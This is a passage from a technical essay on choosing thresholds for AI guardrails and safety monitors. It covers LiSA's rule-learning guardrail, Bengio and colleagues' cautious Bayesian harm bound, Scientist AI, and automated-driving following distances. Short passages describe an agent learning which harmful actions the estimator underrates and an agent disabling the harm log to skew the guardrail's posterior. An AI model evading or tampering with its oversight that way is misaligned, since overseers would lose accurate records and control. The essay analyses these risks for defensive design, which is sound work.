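*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses a posterior for a narrower purpose, and its developers have tested it more thoroughly. It starts with a guardrail, a model that allows or refuses each request to an AI agent. When users report mistakes, a second model turns the reports into general rules, such as one that allows professionals in confidential roles to share public information. A rule based on one mistaken report could cause many new errors, so LiSA applies a general rule only once there is enough evidence for it.

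Each rule has an unknown reliability, the probability that it gives the right answer in a new case. The prior is uniform between 0 and 100%. After s cases that support the rule and c that contradict it, the posterior is Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). LiSA uses the rule only if, under this posterior, the probability that its reliability is at least 55% is 95% or higher.

With no contradictions, the 5th percentile is 0.05^(1/(s + 1)). One supporting case gives 0.22, four give 0.549, which is just below the threshold, and five give 0.61. A single contradiction raises the number of supporting cases needed from five to seven. A slightly sceptical prior, equivalent to one contradiction before any reports arrive, would have the same effect.

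Kim and colleagues simulated deployments of five to ten days on three benchmarks of privacy decisions and harmful agent tasks. They measured F1, which combines how many harmful requests a guardrail catches with how many of its refusals are correct, and averaged it with the same measure for allowed requests. The guardrail alone scored 0.818. With accurate reports, LiSA scored 0.962, and removing the evidence requirement lowered this only to 0.959. The requirement mattered when the reports were unreliable. With 20% of the reported labels flipped at random, the results were:

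| Condition for using a general rule | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.854 |
| Share of supporting cases | 0.883 |
| 5th percentile of the posterior | 0.917 |

The share of supporting cases does worse because, when no cases contradict a rule, the rule gets the same perfect score whether it has one supporting case or 20.

However, random flips are the easiest kind of error for this method to handle. Five colleagues who share a misunderstanding could submit five matching reports, and the posterior would count them as five independent cases. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated. The initial count also includes the reports from which the second model wrote the rule, so five reports in one day that all call for refusal can produce a rule that meets the requirement before anyone has tested it on a new case.

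The 0.55 doesn't come from a cost calculation either. Kim and colleagues call it a conservative starting point and recommend adjusting it to the quality of the reports and the costs of the two errors. LiSA allows separate thresholds for rules that refuse and rules that allow, which could reflect those costs, but the simulations were too short to show whether this works.

### Walker2D's cut-offs

*Breaking the Epistemic Trap* also divides operation into regimes but doesn't calculate their probabilities. In theory, its score measures how entangled the robot's uncertainty about its own state is with its uncertainty about how its body responds, and would be calculated from a posterior over both. That posterior takes too much computation, so in the experiment on Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, the score is the sum of prediction errors, the share of sensors that are hidden and a penalty for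 delayed movements. The cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5 were chosen by looking at the resulting scores.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.036 |
| Hidden sensors | 0.089 |
| Delayed movements | 0.332 |
| Hidden sensors and delayed movements | 0.496 |

The paper describes the upper cut-off, 0.5, as lying in the gap between the last two averages, but it is above both. The average score in the condition that the cut-off is meant to identify is therefore just too low to cross it, although the score did spike to 1.376 before the robot fell. A Bayesian threshold between these two conditions would be 0.414, the midpoint of their averages, if the conditions were equally probable, the two errors equally serious and the scores equally spread out around each average. The paper doesn't provide this information, which isn't needed for cut-offs read directly off the scores.

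The experiment also gives the monitor information that a real robot might lack. The formula takes the number of hidden sensors and the length of the delay as known, and a one-step delay alone adds 0.3 to the score. A robot with an unexpected fault would have to infer the delay from its own movements, and a posterior over regimes would help with that.

### Whose prior?

In the example with two loads, the prior soon stops mattering. An operator who starts out 90% sure of the wrong load needs only four or five more typical tasks to identify the right one than an operator who starts at even odds. But for rare harms, the data that would correct a bad prior may not arrive for years, and until then the threshold depends mostly on the prior. An auditor checking a Bayesian threshold therefore has to examine the operator's reasons for choosing the prior as well as the recorded scores.

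A uniform prior is a substantive assumption, even when it barely changes the result. For a monitor's false-alarm rate, it requires 58 safe units without an alarm to support a 5% limit at 95% probability, instead of the 59 required by the record alone. But applied to the chance of a fatal crash per mile, it implies that a new autonomous car is almost certainly far worse than any human driver. Engineers who have spent years on the design will object, with some reason, and propose a more favourable prior. The regulator may then suspect that they chose it to get the car approved.

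Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed and applied to autonomous vehicles, is a response to this dispute. The assessor specifies only a few beliefs they can defend, rather than a whole prior. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim after updating on the data.

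Suppose the claim is that a car's rate of fatal crashes is at most p per mile, and the assessor can defend one belief, that with probability θ the rate is no higher than some much lower figure, ε. The car then drives n miles without a fatal crash. The worst prior puts all of θ at exactly ε, so that the good car is as bad as the belief allows. It puts the rest just above p, because a car that only barely fails the standard is the one most likely to get through the test without a crash. The resulting confidence in the claim is

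θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−n(p − ε))).

Suppose p is 1.09 per 100 million miles, a common benchmark for deaths on American roads, and ε is a hundredth of that. Without any prior belief, 95% confidence requires about 275 million miles without a fatal crash. If the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets the stricter figure, ε, the requirement falls to about 69 million miles. If the assessor is only 50% sure, it is 273 million, almost the same as with no prior belief.

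With a belief of 95%, the car would need no test miles. The method prevents an assessor from hiding optimism in the shape of the prior, but the result still depends heavily on the stated belief, and the evidence for that belief has to come from elsewhere, such as an analysis of the design. The method's advantage is that the dispute is now about one number that everyone can see.

The belief that the crash rate is no higher than ε allows a rate of zero, at which a crash is impossible. After a single fatal crash, the worst prior would therefore put all of θ on a rate of zero, and the confidence would fall to zero, however many miles the car had driven. To avoid this, the assessor also has to defend the belief that no car's crash rate is below some positive minimum.

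The same formula applies to a monitor's false alarms, with (1 − p)^n and (1 − ε)^n in place of the exponentials. From the record alone, an operator needs 59 safe units without an alarm to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. An operator who is already 90% sure that the rate is at most 1% needs 19, and one who is 50% sure needs 72.

A conservative method also has to specify which error it is conservative about. Suppose the operator of the example monitor can defend only a probability of heavy load between 10% and 50%, which gives thresholds from 1.56 to 1.78. If the aim is to limit the total loss from both errors, the worst prior is a 50% probability of heavy load, because losses are higher in that regime, and the threshold is 1.78. An operator most concerned about missed harm would choose 1.56. Compared with 1.78, this raises the detection rate from 89% to 93% but increases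 false alarms under heavy load from 22% to 29%.

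## A Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks every action an AI agent proposes and rejects it if a cautious estimate of the probability of harm exceeds a fixed limit. The estimate is the score, the limit is the alarm threshold, and an alarm blocks the action. To calculate the estimate, the guardrail keeps one prior and searches for the worst plausible hypothesis, whereas conservative Bayesian inference searches for the worst prior that fits an assessor's stated beliefs.

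A hypothesis here is a full account of how the agent's surroundings behave. It gives a probability for every possible observation and a probability of harm for every action. The guardrail doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the majority can outweigh a correct member who predicts harm. Always adopting the highest estimate ensures that the committee never goes below the correct member's estimate, but it also lets one member with baseless fears block every action. The guardrail therefore takes the highest estimate only among hypotheses that remain reasonably plausible given the data.

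### Independent data

The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The list of hypotheses may be infinite, as long as it is possible to number them one by one. No two of them may predict exactly the same observations, and the true one must be on the list with a prior probability above zero. The argument then has three steps:

1. As data accumulate, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis approaches 100%. From some point on, it is the highest on the list.
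2. For a proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that hypothesis. The hypothesis with the largest product is the cautious one.
3. The cautious hypothesis has at least as large a product as the true one, but no higher a posterior probability. Its probability of harm must therefore be at least as high as the true one.

If the action is safe enough under the cautious hypothesis, it is safe enough in reality. However, the theorem doesn't specify when the true hypothesis becomes the most probable, and that can take a long time if a rival hypothesis makes similar predictions. Suppose the true fault rate is one in 1,000 operations, and the rate under a rival hypothesis is twice that. Starting from even odds, it takes about 15,000 observations on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the true rate.

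### Dependent data

An agent's observations usually depend on its own earlier actions, so they aren't independent. Without independence, the true hypothesis may never have the highest posterior probability, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far below the highest.

The reason is Ville's inequality, the rule about gamblers that also limits false alarms in Cao and colleagues' monitor. One divided by the posterior probability of the true hypothesis behaves like the money of someone who bets against the truth, so on average it never grows. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, this posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 10% and δ is 5%, the floor is 0.5%.

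The guardrail uses this floor to decide which hypotheses it can ignore. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps each one that holds at least a share β of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it (the paper calls this share α). If

β < δ × prior probability of the true hypothesis,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true hypothesis. The highest probability of harm among the hypotheses it keeps is then an upper bound on the true probability, for every action and at every time.

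This result requires neither independence nor hypotheses that predict different observations. But to choose β, the operator has to know how much prior probability the true hypothesis had, without knowing which hypothesis that is. If the list of hypotheses is finite, the operator can use the smallest prior probability on it. An infinite list has no smallest prior probability, so the operator has to assume that the true hypothesis's prior probability was not too small.

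### Three hypotheses about a folder

Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder and the guardrail's limit is a 1% probability of harm. The guardrail considers three hypotheses, which started with equal priors. After some evidence, they stand as follows:

| What the folder contains | Posterior probability | Probability that deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 90% | 0.1% |
| Old drafts | 8% | 0.5% |
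| The only copy of a former customer's records | 2% | 30% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posterior, is 0.09% + 0.04% + 0.6%, or 0.73%. A guardrail that used the average would allow the deletion. The cautious guardrail's decision depends on β:

| Cut-off β | Confidence in the bound | Hypotheses kept | Bound on harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | Temporary files | 0.1% | Allow |
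| 5% | 85% | Temporary files, old drafts | 0.5% | Allow |
| 1% | 97% | All three | 30% | Reject |

The confidence is 1 − β/(1/3), where 1/3 is the prior. Raising the confidence from 85% to 97% makes the bound 60 times higher, because the guardrail can no longer ignore the customer's records.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, which divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. Here it gives 36% at 95% confidence and 180% at 99%, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

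After a rejection, the agent can look for more evidence, provided that looking is safe. Suppose it searches the backup system for an identical copy of the folder. The search would find one 90% of the time if the folder held temporary files or drafts, but only 1% of the time, by mistake, if it held the only copy of the records. If the search finds a match, the probability of the third hypothesis falls to about 0.02%. At a β of 1%, the guardrail then drops that hypothesis, the bound falls to 0.5%, and the deletion can go ahead.

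By the cost rule, the first rejection was a mistake if the posterior is accurate. A limit of 1% means that harm is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal. The right number to compare with that limit is the posterior average of 0.73%, so deleting has the lower expected loss. An operator who derives a limit from the cost rule and then applies it to the cautious bound is stricter than the rule justifies.

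The cautious bound is easier to defend when the same hypothesis applies to many actions. Suppose the agent wants to delete 100 folders of the same kind. The expected number of harmful deletions is 0.73, but there is a 2% chance that all the folders hold customer records, in which case about 30 deletions would do harm. An operator who could tolerate an occasional loss but not 30 at once has a reason to consider the worst plausible hypothesis. So does an operator who distrusts the posterior, since moving a few percentage points of probability to the third hypothesis would push the average over the limit.

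### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten slot-machine arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has, but a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updates them after every pull. It tends to choose arms with a high expected reward.

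If a single reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the best arm's mean reward, averaged over many simulated games. An arm whose mean equals the limit has a 50% chance of causing an explosion on each pull, so seeking higher rewards makes an explosion more likely. Bengio and colleagues built in this conflict deliberately, as a small model of cases where profit and safety conflict. An episode also ends after 25 pulls, or earlier if the guardrail rejects every arm.

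The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several limits on the probability of an explosion per pull. One guardrail was given the true hidden list to show what perfect knowledge would achieve.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true list | Near zero at strict limits, high at 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over the posterior | Zero at strict limits, frequent at looser ones | Generally lower than with the true list |
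| Cautious, dependent data, β near 0 | Low, even at looser limits | Low |
| Cautious, dependent data, β near 1 | Frequent | Rises with the risk taken, but starts to fall at the 10% limit |
| Cautious, independent data | Low | Low |

A 10% limit isn't safe even with perfect knowledge, because it applies to each pull and the risks accumulate over an episode, as false alarms do over the steps of a task. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 pulls at 10% each give a 93% chance of death. Keeping the chance per episode within 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per pull.

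With β near 0, the cautious guardrail avoided explosions by rejecting almost everything. With middling values, it performed much like the plain average, sometimes with both more deaths and less reward. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence only if β is below 1 in 20,480, because each of the 1,024 lists has a prior of only about 0.1%. If β is above about 1 in 1,000, the theorem guarantees nothing. An operator who wanted the guarantee in this game would probably have had to accept an agent that did very little.

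Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of an explosion, this time with an agent that chose arms at random and with no rejections or deaths. For larger values of β, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true probability of 50%, the bound was usually too low when β was large. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. Anyone who validates such a guardrail should therefore check its estimates for dangerous actions separately.

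### When the truth is not on the list

Both results fail if the true hypothesis has zero prior probability. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. Suppose the coin is fair, but the guardrail considers only the hypotheses that heads comes up 70% of the time or 30% of the time. Getting ten more heads than tails is ordinary in 100 fair tosses, yet it puts the odds at about 4,800 to 1 in favour of the 70% hypothesis. As the tosses continue, the odds will keep swinging this far in both directions forever. If heads represented harm, the guardrail would at times be almost certain that the risk was 30% when it was really 50%.

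*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* (2026) argues that nobody can confirm that the true hypothesis is on the list without already having the assurance the bound was meant to provide. Someone would have to verify that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible. For an agent with open-ended tasks, that amounts to the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. The draft doesn't present this as a refutation of the paper, which it calls an honest first step whose conditions still need work. LessWrong, a discussion site, automatically rejected the draft under its rule against text written with language models, but anyone can check the argument against the paper.

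The objection is much weaker for a narrow system whose possible faults engineers can list, such as a pump with six known failure modes. The draft also slightly overstates its case in claiming that there is no fallback if the list contains only approximately correct hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. But closeness here means how well a hypothesis predicts the observations. A hypothesis could predict ordinary days almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the one action that causes a disaster, so this fallback doesn't make the bound on harm valid.

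One response is to make the list enormous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows any causal model that language, mathematics or computer code can express, with a prior that favours short descriptions. Every known scientific model should then be on the list. This broad prior makes it more likely that the list includes the truth, but under the earlier bound the guardrail must also consider far less probable hypotheses. Suppose each extra bit of description halves the prior, and the true hypothesis takes 100 bits, about as much as a dozen letters of text. Its prior is then about 1 in 10^30, and for 95% confidence β must be below about 4 in 10^32.

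Data can push a wrong hypothesis below even that cut-off if the hypothesis predicts the observations badly. But if a hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one about everything observed so far, and differs only in predicting catastrophe from some untried action, the data don't make it less probable relative to the true one. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among their open problems. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would provide evidence about actions the guardrail would otherwise never allow.

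### Approximation and the meaning of harm

A computer can exactly update the probabilities of 1,024 hypotheses, but not of every hypothesis that ordinary language can express. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for cautious hypotheses quickly. They acknowledge that finding the set of plausible hypotheses is much harder than approximating the posterior. The bound may depend on a dangerous but improbable hypothesis, which an approximation is likely to miss. If a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 1 in 20,000, a random sample of 1,000 hypotheses from the posterior has only about a 5% chance of including it.

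The errors may not be random either, because the agent proposing actions could learn which harmful ones the estimator underrates. A margin based on average error would not protect against this.

The guardrail also needs a definition of harm, which Bengio and colleagues left to future work in the first version of the paper. In the revised version, they note that developers don't have to write down a safety rule but still need a process that produces data about harm, and they leave that process to future work too. Because ordinary language is ambiguous, they suggest giving each interpretation of a rule its own probability. A cautious guardrail could then reject an action that is harmful under at least one plausible interpretation.

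An agent that tampers with harm records can skew the posterior. Suppose one hypothesis predicts actual harm, and another predicts only what the incident log will record as harm. While the log is accurate, both fit the data equally well, so more evidence doesn't change the odds between them. If an agent disables the log, the data start to favour the second hypothesis, under which unrecorded harm doesn't count. With a small enough β, the guardrail very probably still keeps both hypotheses until the log first fails. If the true hypothesis counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt.

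### A limit chosen by the designer

The 2026 paper describes a different guardrail, for a system called Scientist AI. The system's core is a predictor that developers train to approximate a Bayesian posterior, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail calculates how much higher the predicted log-odds of harm are if the answer is released than if it is withheld. If the increase reaches a trigger level, the guardrail withholds the answer. The calculation uses the predictor's overall probability of harm, which averages over hypotheses, and doesn't involve searching for a cautious hypothesis. The designer is supposed to set a low trigger to allow for estimation errors.

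A limit in log-odds restricts the relative increase in risk more than the absolute increase. A trigger of 0.7 would let an answer raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from 10% to 18%. Few people would find these increases equally acceptable. The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false if someone urgently needs medical advice.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set a second limit on the extra risk from the whole deployment, because many small increases can add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of the same harm by 0.05 and the increases added together, the odds would rise by a factor of about 148, turning a risk of one in a million into roughly one in 6,700. For a deployment of limited length, the designer could divide this limit among the answers, but would first have to show how the increases combine.

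Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose guarded deployment would exceed this second limit. Before training, some share of the predictors at each level of training loss is dangerous. The bound is the largest of these shares, multiplied by a factor for how much training could increase that share. Nobody can currently calculate either quantity directly. A stricter limit allows less harm but classifies more predictors as dangerous, which can weaken the theorem's assurance that training will avoid them.

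The theorem therefore can't determine the limit, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a "normative certification threshold fixed by the designer". They also say that people should choose which event counts as harm, but they call this a difficult question and don't resolve it. Whoever has authority over the system should decide whether the designer is the right person to make these choices.

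The earlier guardrail requires two decisions of this kind, one on the acceptable probability of harm and one on δ, the chance that the bound fails. The two values have to be chosen together. With a limit of 0.1% and a δ of 5%, the operator can guarantee only that the overall probability of harm from an allowed action is at most 5.1%. Nearly all of that 5.1% comes from the chance that the guardrail dropped the true hypothesis.

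In the folder example, the bound after the backup search was 0.5%, so a limit of 1% allows the deletion and a limit of 0.1% forbids it. More evidence about the folder could change the bound, but it can't determine which limit is right, because that depends on how many needless refusals someone will accept to avoid losing a customer's records.

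## Following distance in automated driving

A limit on the probability of harm is hard to argue about when nobody can calculate the probability well, and driving offers a simpler case. An automated car that follows another too closely will hit it if the car ahead brakes hard, so a monitor can raise an alarm whenever the gap is shorter than a safe distance. The gap is the monitor's score, with smaller values being more suspicious, and the safe distance is the alarm threshold. The formula for the safe distance comes from physics, but the braking values in it can come from recorded driving, a posterior or a regulator, and the choice of values can more than double the distance.

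### The formula

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed the formula as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. All three authors worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

Suppose the rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rear car has to be ready for. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The safe distance then follows in three steps:

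1. During the response time ρ, the rear car may still be accelerating at a rate of up to a. It travels up to v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of up to v_r + ρa.
2. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_rear and travels up to (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_rear) before it stops.
3. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_front and travels at least v_f²/(2b_front) before it stops.

The gap has to cover the difference:

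d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_rear) − v_f²/(2b_front),

or zero if this is negative. Comparing the two stopping points is enough as long as b_rear is smaller than b_front. In that case, once the rear car is the faster of the two it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

If the rear car brakes harder than the front one, the cars can touch while both are still moving, and the formula gives too short a distance. With both cars at 30 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking of 8 m/s² for the rear car and 6 m/s² for the front car, the formula gives about 3 m, but the cars need almost 7 m to avoid a collision.

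With the same speeds, response time and acceleration, more usual braking values give these distances:

| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Safe distance | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m | 1.4 s | 2,240 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 85 m | 2.8 s | 1,200 |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 96 m | 3.2 s | 1,060 |

The last column assumes that every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the safe distance. It gives a rough idea of how much caution reduces the capacity of a busy motorway, but leaves out the effect of drivers who would pull into an 85 m gap and set off the alarm again.

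The following distance also depends on the response time. *SafeCast* (2025), which describes a system for predicting the movements of other cars, uses 0.8 s for highways. This would lengthen the distance from 43 m to 59 m.

### A proof with assumptions

Under RSS, once the alarm signals that the gap is too short, the rear car may accelerate at up to a for the response time and must then brake at b_rear or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead. The car starts with a safe gap, and each alarm ends without a collision, either with a safe gap or at a standstill. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the argument with the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves that the rule for following distance is both safe and optimal.

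The proof holds only if the front car never brakes harder than b_front. If the monitor assumes a b_rear of 6 m/s² and a b_front of 8 m/s², and allows a gap of 43 m, a front car that brakes at 10 m/s² could be hit at about 42 km/h. An infinite b_front would make the proof cover every front car, but the monitor would have to assume that any of them could stop instantly. With a b_rear of 4 m/s², the safe distance would then be 141 m.

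Mobileye's researchers had good reason to prefer a proof to a driving record. They put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours and argue that society will expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Testing for one fatality per billion hours would take on the order of a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and three times as many miles for 95% confidence. A change to the software would mean starting again. With the formula, whether the car drives safely depends partly on whether the values of ρ, a, b_rear and b_front are right, and setting them still requires evidence or a decision.

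### Extremes in recorded driving

The two braking values require different records. A manufacturer can measure b_rear on a test track by braking repeatedly and using the weakest stop as the value. With 299 independent stops, it can be 95% confident that at most 1% of future stops under the same conditions will be weaker. Worn tyres, a heavy load or rain would change the conditions, so this bound would no longer apply. Measuring b_rear deserves the most effort, because lowering it from 6 to 4 m/s² adds 42 m to the following distance, while raising b_front from 8 to 10 m/s² adds only 11 m.

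To set b_front, the manufacturer has to know how hard other people's cars might brake. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used a method from an IEEE standard to extract limits on other road users' movements from driving data. *SafeCast* also infers braking limits from recorded movements, because the limits vary with the road surface, the weather, the vehicle and the driver.

Ordinary traffic contains very little hard braking. The highD data set contains about 110,000 vehicle recordings, made by drone at six places on German motorways. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) extracted from it 20,351 cases in which the car ahead slowed down. That car decelerated at more than 2 m/s² in only 482 of them, and the data contained no collisions or near-collisions. The hardest braking in such a record mainly reflects how hard drivers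 needed to brake on those days, which is probably well below what their cars could do. A safe distance calculated from it would be too short.

Even if those 482 events were a fair sample of hard braking, an operator who set b_front at the highest value among them could be 95% confident only that at most about one in 160 future events would exceed that value. The number of independent events is probably smaller than 482, because one traffic jam can make dozens of drivers brake in turn.

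Unlike with a language-model score, the operator doesn't have to extrapolate from the record, because tyre friction limits how hard a car can brake. If the coefficient of friction is 1.0, the limit is about 9.8 m/s², so the 10 m/s² in the table is close to a physical worst case for ordinary tyres on a dry road. With a b_rear of 6 m/s², using 10 m/s² instead of 8 lengthens the safe distance from 43 to 54 m. An operator with little reliable data on emergency braking could reasonably accept the extra 11 m rather than debate what limit the data support.

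### Braking as a matter of probability

A fixed value set for the worst road is needlessly strict on a good one. A Bayesian monitor could estimate how slippery the road is from the rain sensor, the temperature and the behaviour of the car's wheels. *A Bayesian Programming Approach to Car-following Model Calibration and Validation* (2023) addresses a related problem, using limited data to estimate models of how drivers follow one another. The models' parameters include the deceleration a driver wants in normal and emergency braking. An alarm instead needs a posterior for what both cars can do on the road they are on, so the numbers in the example below are only illustrative.

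Suppose the right braking rates on a dry road are 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, which give a minimum safe gap of 43 m. On a wet road they are 4 and 6 m/s², which give 66 m. The current gap is 55 m, which is safe if the road is dry but too short if it is wet. Suppose also that the front car has a one in 100,000 chance of braking at its limit before the gap can open up, and that a crash is a million times as bad as a needless slowdown.

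On a wet road, failing to raise the alarm is as bad, in expectation, as ten needless slowdowns. Under the cost rule, the monitor should therefore raise the alarm once the probability of a wet road exceeds about 10%.

If the chance of full braking were one in two million, the expected loss from staying silent would be only half the loss from a slowdown, so the monitor should stay silent even if the road were known to be wet. The main difference from RSS is that RSS requires a gap long enough for hard braking by the front car, however unlikely that braking is. The Bayesian rule can therefore accept a gap that the RSS proof rules out. Whether this is justified depends on how well the chance of an emergency stop is known, and a car might drive for months without encountering one. Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this kind of dispute over a prior.

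A posterior does have one clear advantage over separate extremes, because it can keep track of which values occur together. An operator who took the weakest braking of the rear car from wet roads and the strongest braking of the front car from dry roads would combine 4 with 8 m/s² and get 85 m. Neither road in the example requires more than 66 m. (The combination isn't impossible, since the front car may have better tyres, but it should be less common than either value alone.)

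It can also show how much following distance the uncertainty about b_rear adds. Suppose the operator's posterior for b_rear on a dry road is a normal distribution with a mean of 6 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and b_front is 8 m/s². The cars must then be 63 m apart for the distance to be long enough with 99% probability. If more brake tests halved the standard deviation, that distance would fall to 52 m.

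### The numbers in UN Regulation No. 157

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought regulators should set the values of the RSS parameters, possibly with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) likewise describes the parameters as a balance between safety and usefulness that should match what a society expects.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains many numbers of this kind. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways and similar roads without further input from the driver. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amended version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stop.

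Up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets a minimum time gap to the car ahead that rises with speed. For passenger cars, the gap is 1.1 s at 10 km/h and 1.6 s (26.7 m) at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, the RSS formula gives 20 m if the following car brakes at 6 m/s² and the car ahead at 8 m/s², and 34 m if the following car brakes at only 4 m/s². The regulation's distance is between the two. For heavy vehicles at 60 km/h, the minimum gap is 2.4 s (40 m).

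Above 60 km/h, the regulation refers to the minimum following distances of the country where the car is driving, so it gives no distance of its own for the example at 30 m/s (108 km/h). It does require the car to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes at full power, unless that car has just cut in and left too little room. The manufacturer has to work out the distance needed.

The regulation also has a rule for a slower car that cuts in from the next lane. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, the time until the cars would touch at their current speeds, is greater than

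v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the speed difference. This is the same physics as in RSS. The car closes in at v_rel for 0.35 s and then brakes at 6 m/s² until it is no faster than the car ahead. Dividing the distance this takes by v_rel gives the formula. If the automated car is 10 m/s faster, the limit is 1.18 s, or 11.8 m. The measurement applies at the moment when the intruding car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s before that.

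A longer response time makes an RSS monitor stricter because it increases the safe distance, but it would make the cut-in rule more lenient, even though the rule's arithmetic resembles that of an alarm. Raising the response time from 0.35 to 0.75 s would raise the limit in the example from 11.8 to 15.8 m, and manufacturers would no longer have to prevent collisions with cars that cut in between those two distances. Anyone who copies a value from a regulation into a monitor should check whether a higher value makes the regulation, and then the monitor, stricter or more lenient.

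### Two model drivers

For other cases, the regulation uses a simulated "competent and careful human driver" to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. An annex describes two such drivers, either of which can be used for guidance.

The first model assumes a driver who notices a cut-in when the other car has strayed more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver counts the cut-in as dangerous if the time to collision is below 2 s. Judging the risk takes 0.4 s and starting to brake takes another 0.75 s, after which the car's deceleration reaches 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) within 0.6 s. If the car ahead in the same lane slows down, the driver starts judging the risk only once that car's deceleration exceeds 5 m/s².

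The second is the Fuzzy Safety Model, which Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) proposed at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Under this model, the car brakes gently at first and harder as the gap shrinks. Its reaction time is 0.75 s, its comfortable braking is 4 m/s² and its maximum braking is 6 m/s², while the other car's assumed maximum is 7 m/s². The model leaves 2 m between the cars when they stop.

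With these values and both cars at 30 m/s, the second model starts to brake when the gap falls below about 75 m. The braking increases steadily, reaching 2.5 m/s² at 50 m and 4 m/s² at 35 m. Because it starts gently, a false alarm over a slightly short gap is barely noticeable. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) loses this advantage by reducing the model to a yes-or-no check of whether the situation is safe. If the alarm sounded as soon as the model would start to brake, the threshold at 30 m/s would be about 75 m.

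The annex gives the braking values for a road friction of 1.0. It lists friction among the further conditions that a test could include, but gives no second set of values for rain or snow. The regulation only requires the car to adapt its speed to bad weather.

### Where the official values came from

The paragraph with the cut-in rule gives no reasons for 6 m/s² or 0.35 s. GlobalAutoRegs, an online archive of vehicle regulation documents, holds some of the history. Its *UN Regulation No. 157* lists two sets of documents from January 2020, a Japanese proposal for cut-in thresholds and comments on deceleration thresholds from associations of carmakers and suppliers, as well as a carmakers' paper on cut-ins from February. Germany explained its own reasoning that month, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020), and the terms of the formula were still open when the UN working party discussed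 them.

Negotiation is a legitimate way to set such a number, since someone has to decide which collisions a manufacturer must prevent. But it makes the number hard to revise on evidence, because nobody outside the negotiation can tell how much of it was measured and how much was compromise. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, found a similar gap for the first model driver, whose values appear in the regulation without a source or rationale, although a document from Japan's carmakers provides some background.

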